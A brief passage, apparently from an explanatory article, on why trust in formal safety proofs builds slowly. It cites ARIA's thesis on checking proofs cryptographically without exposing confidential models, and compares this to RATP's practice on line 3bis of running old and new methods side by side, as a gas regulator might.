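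Trust may be the slowest part to change. ARIA points out in its thesis that a proof has value only if other people are willing to rely on it. They need a reason to believe it applies to the actual system, perhaps without seeing the confidential model behind it. Cryptographic methods can check a proof without revealing its contents, though ARIA thinks adapting them to this scale needs more work.

Like RATP on line 3bis, a gas regulator would probably want to run the new method alongside the old one for a while and compare the results, to find out whether the valves in the model match the ones in the ground.
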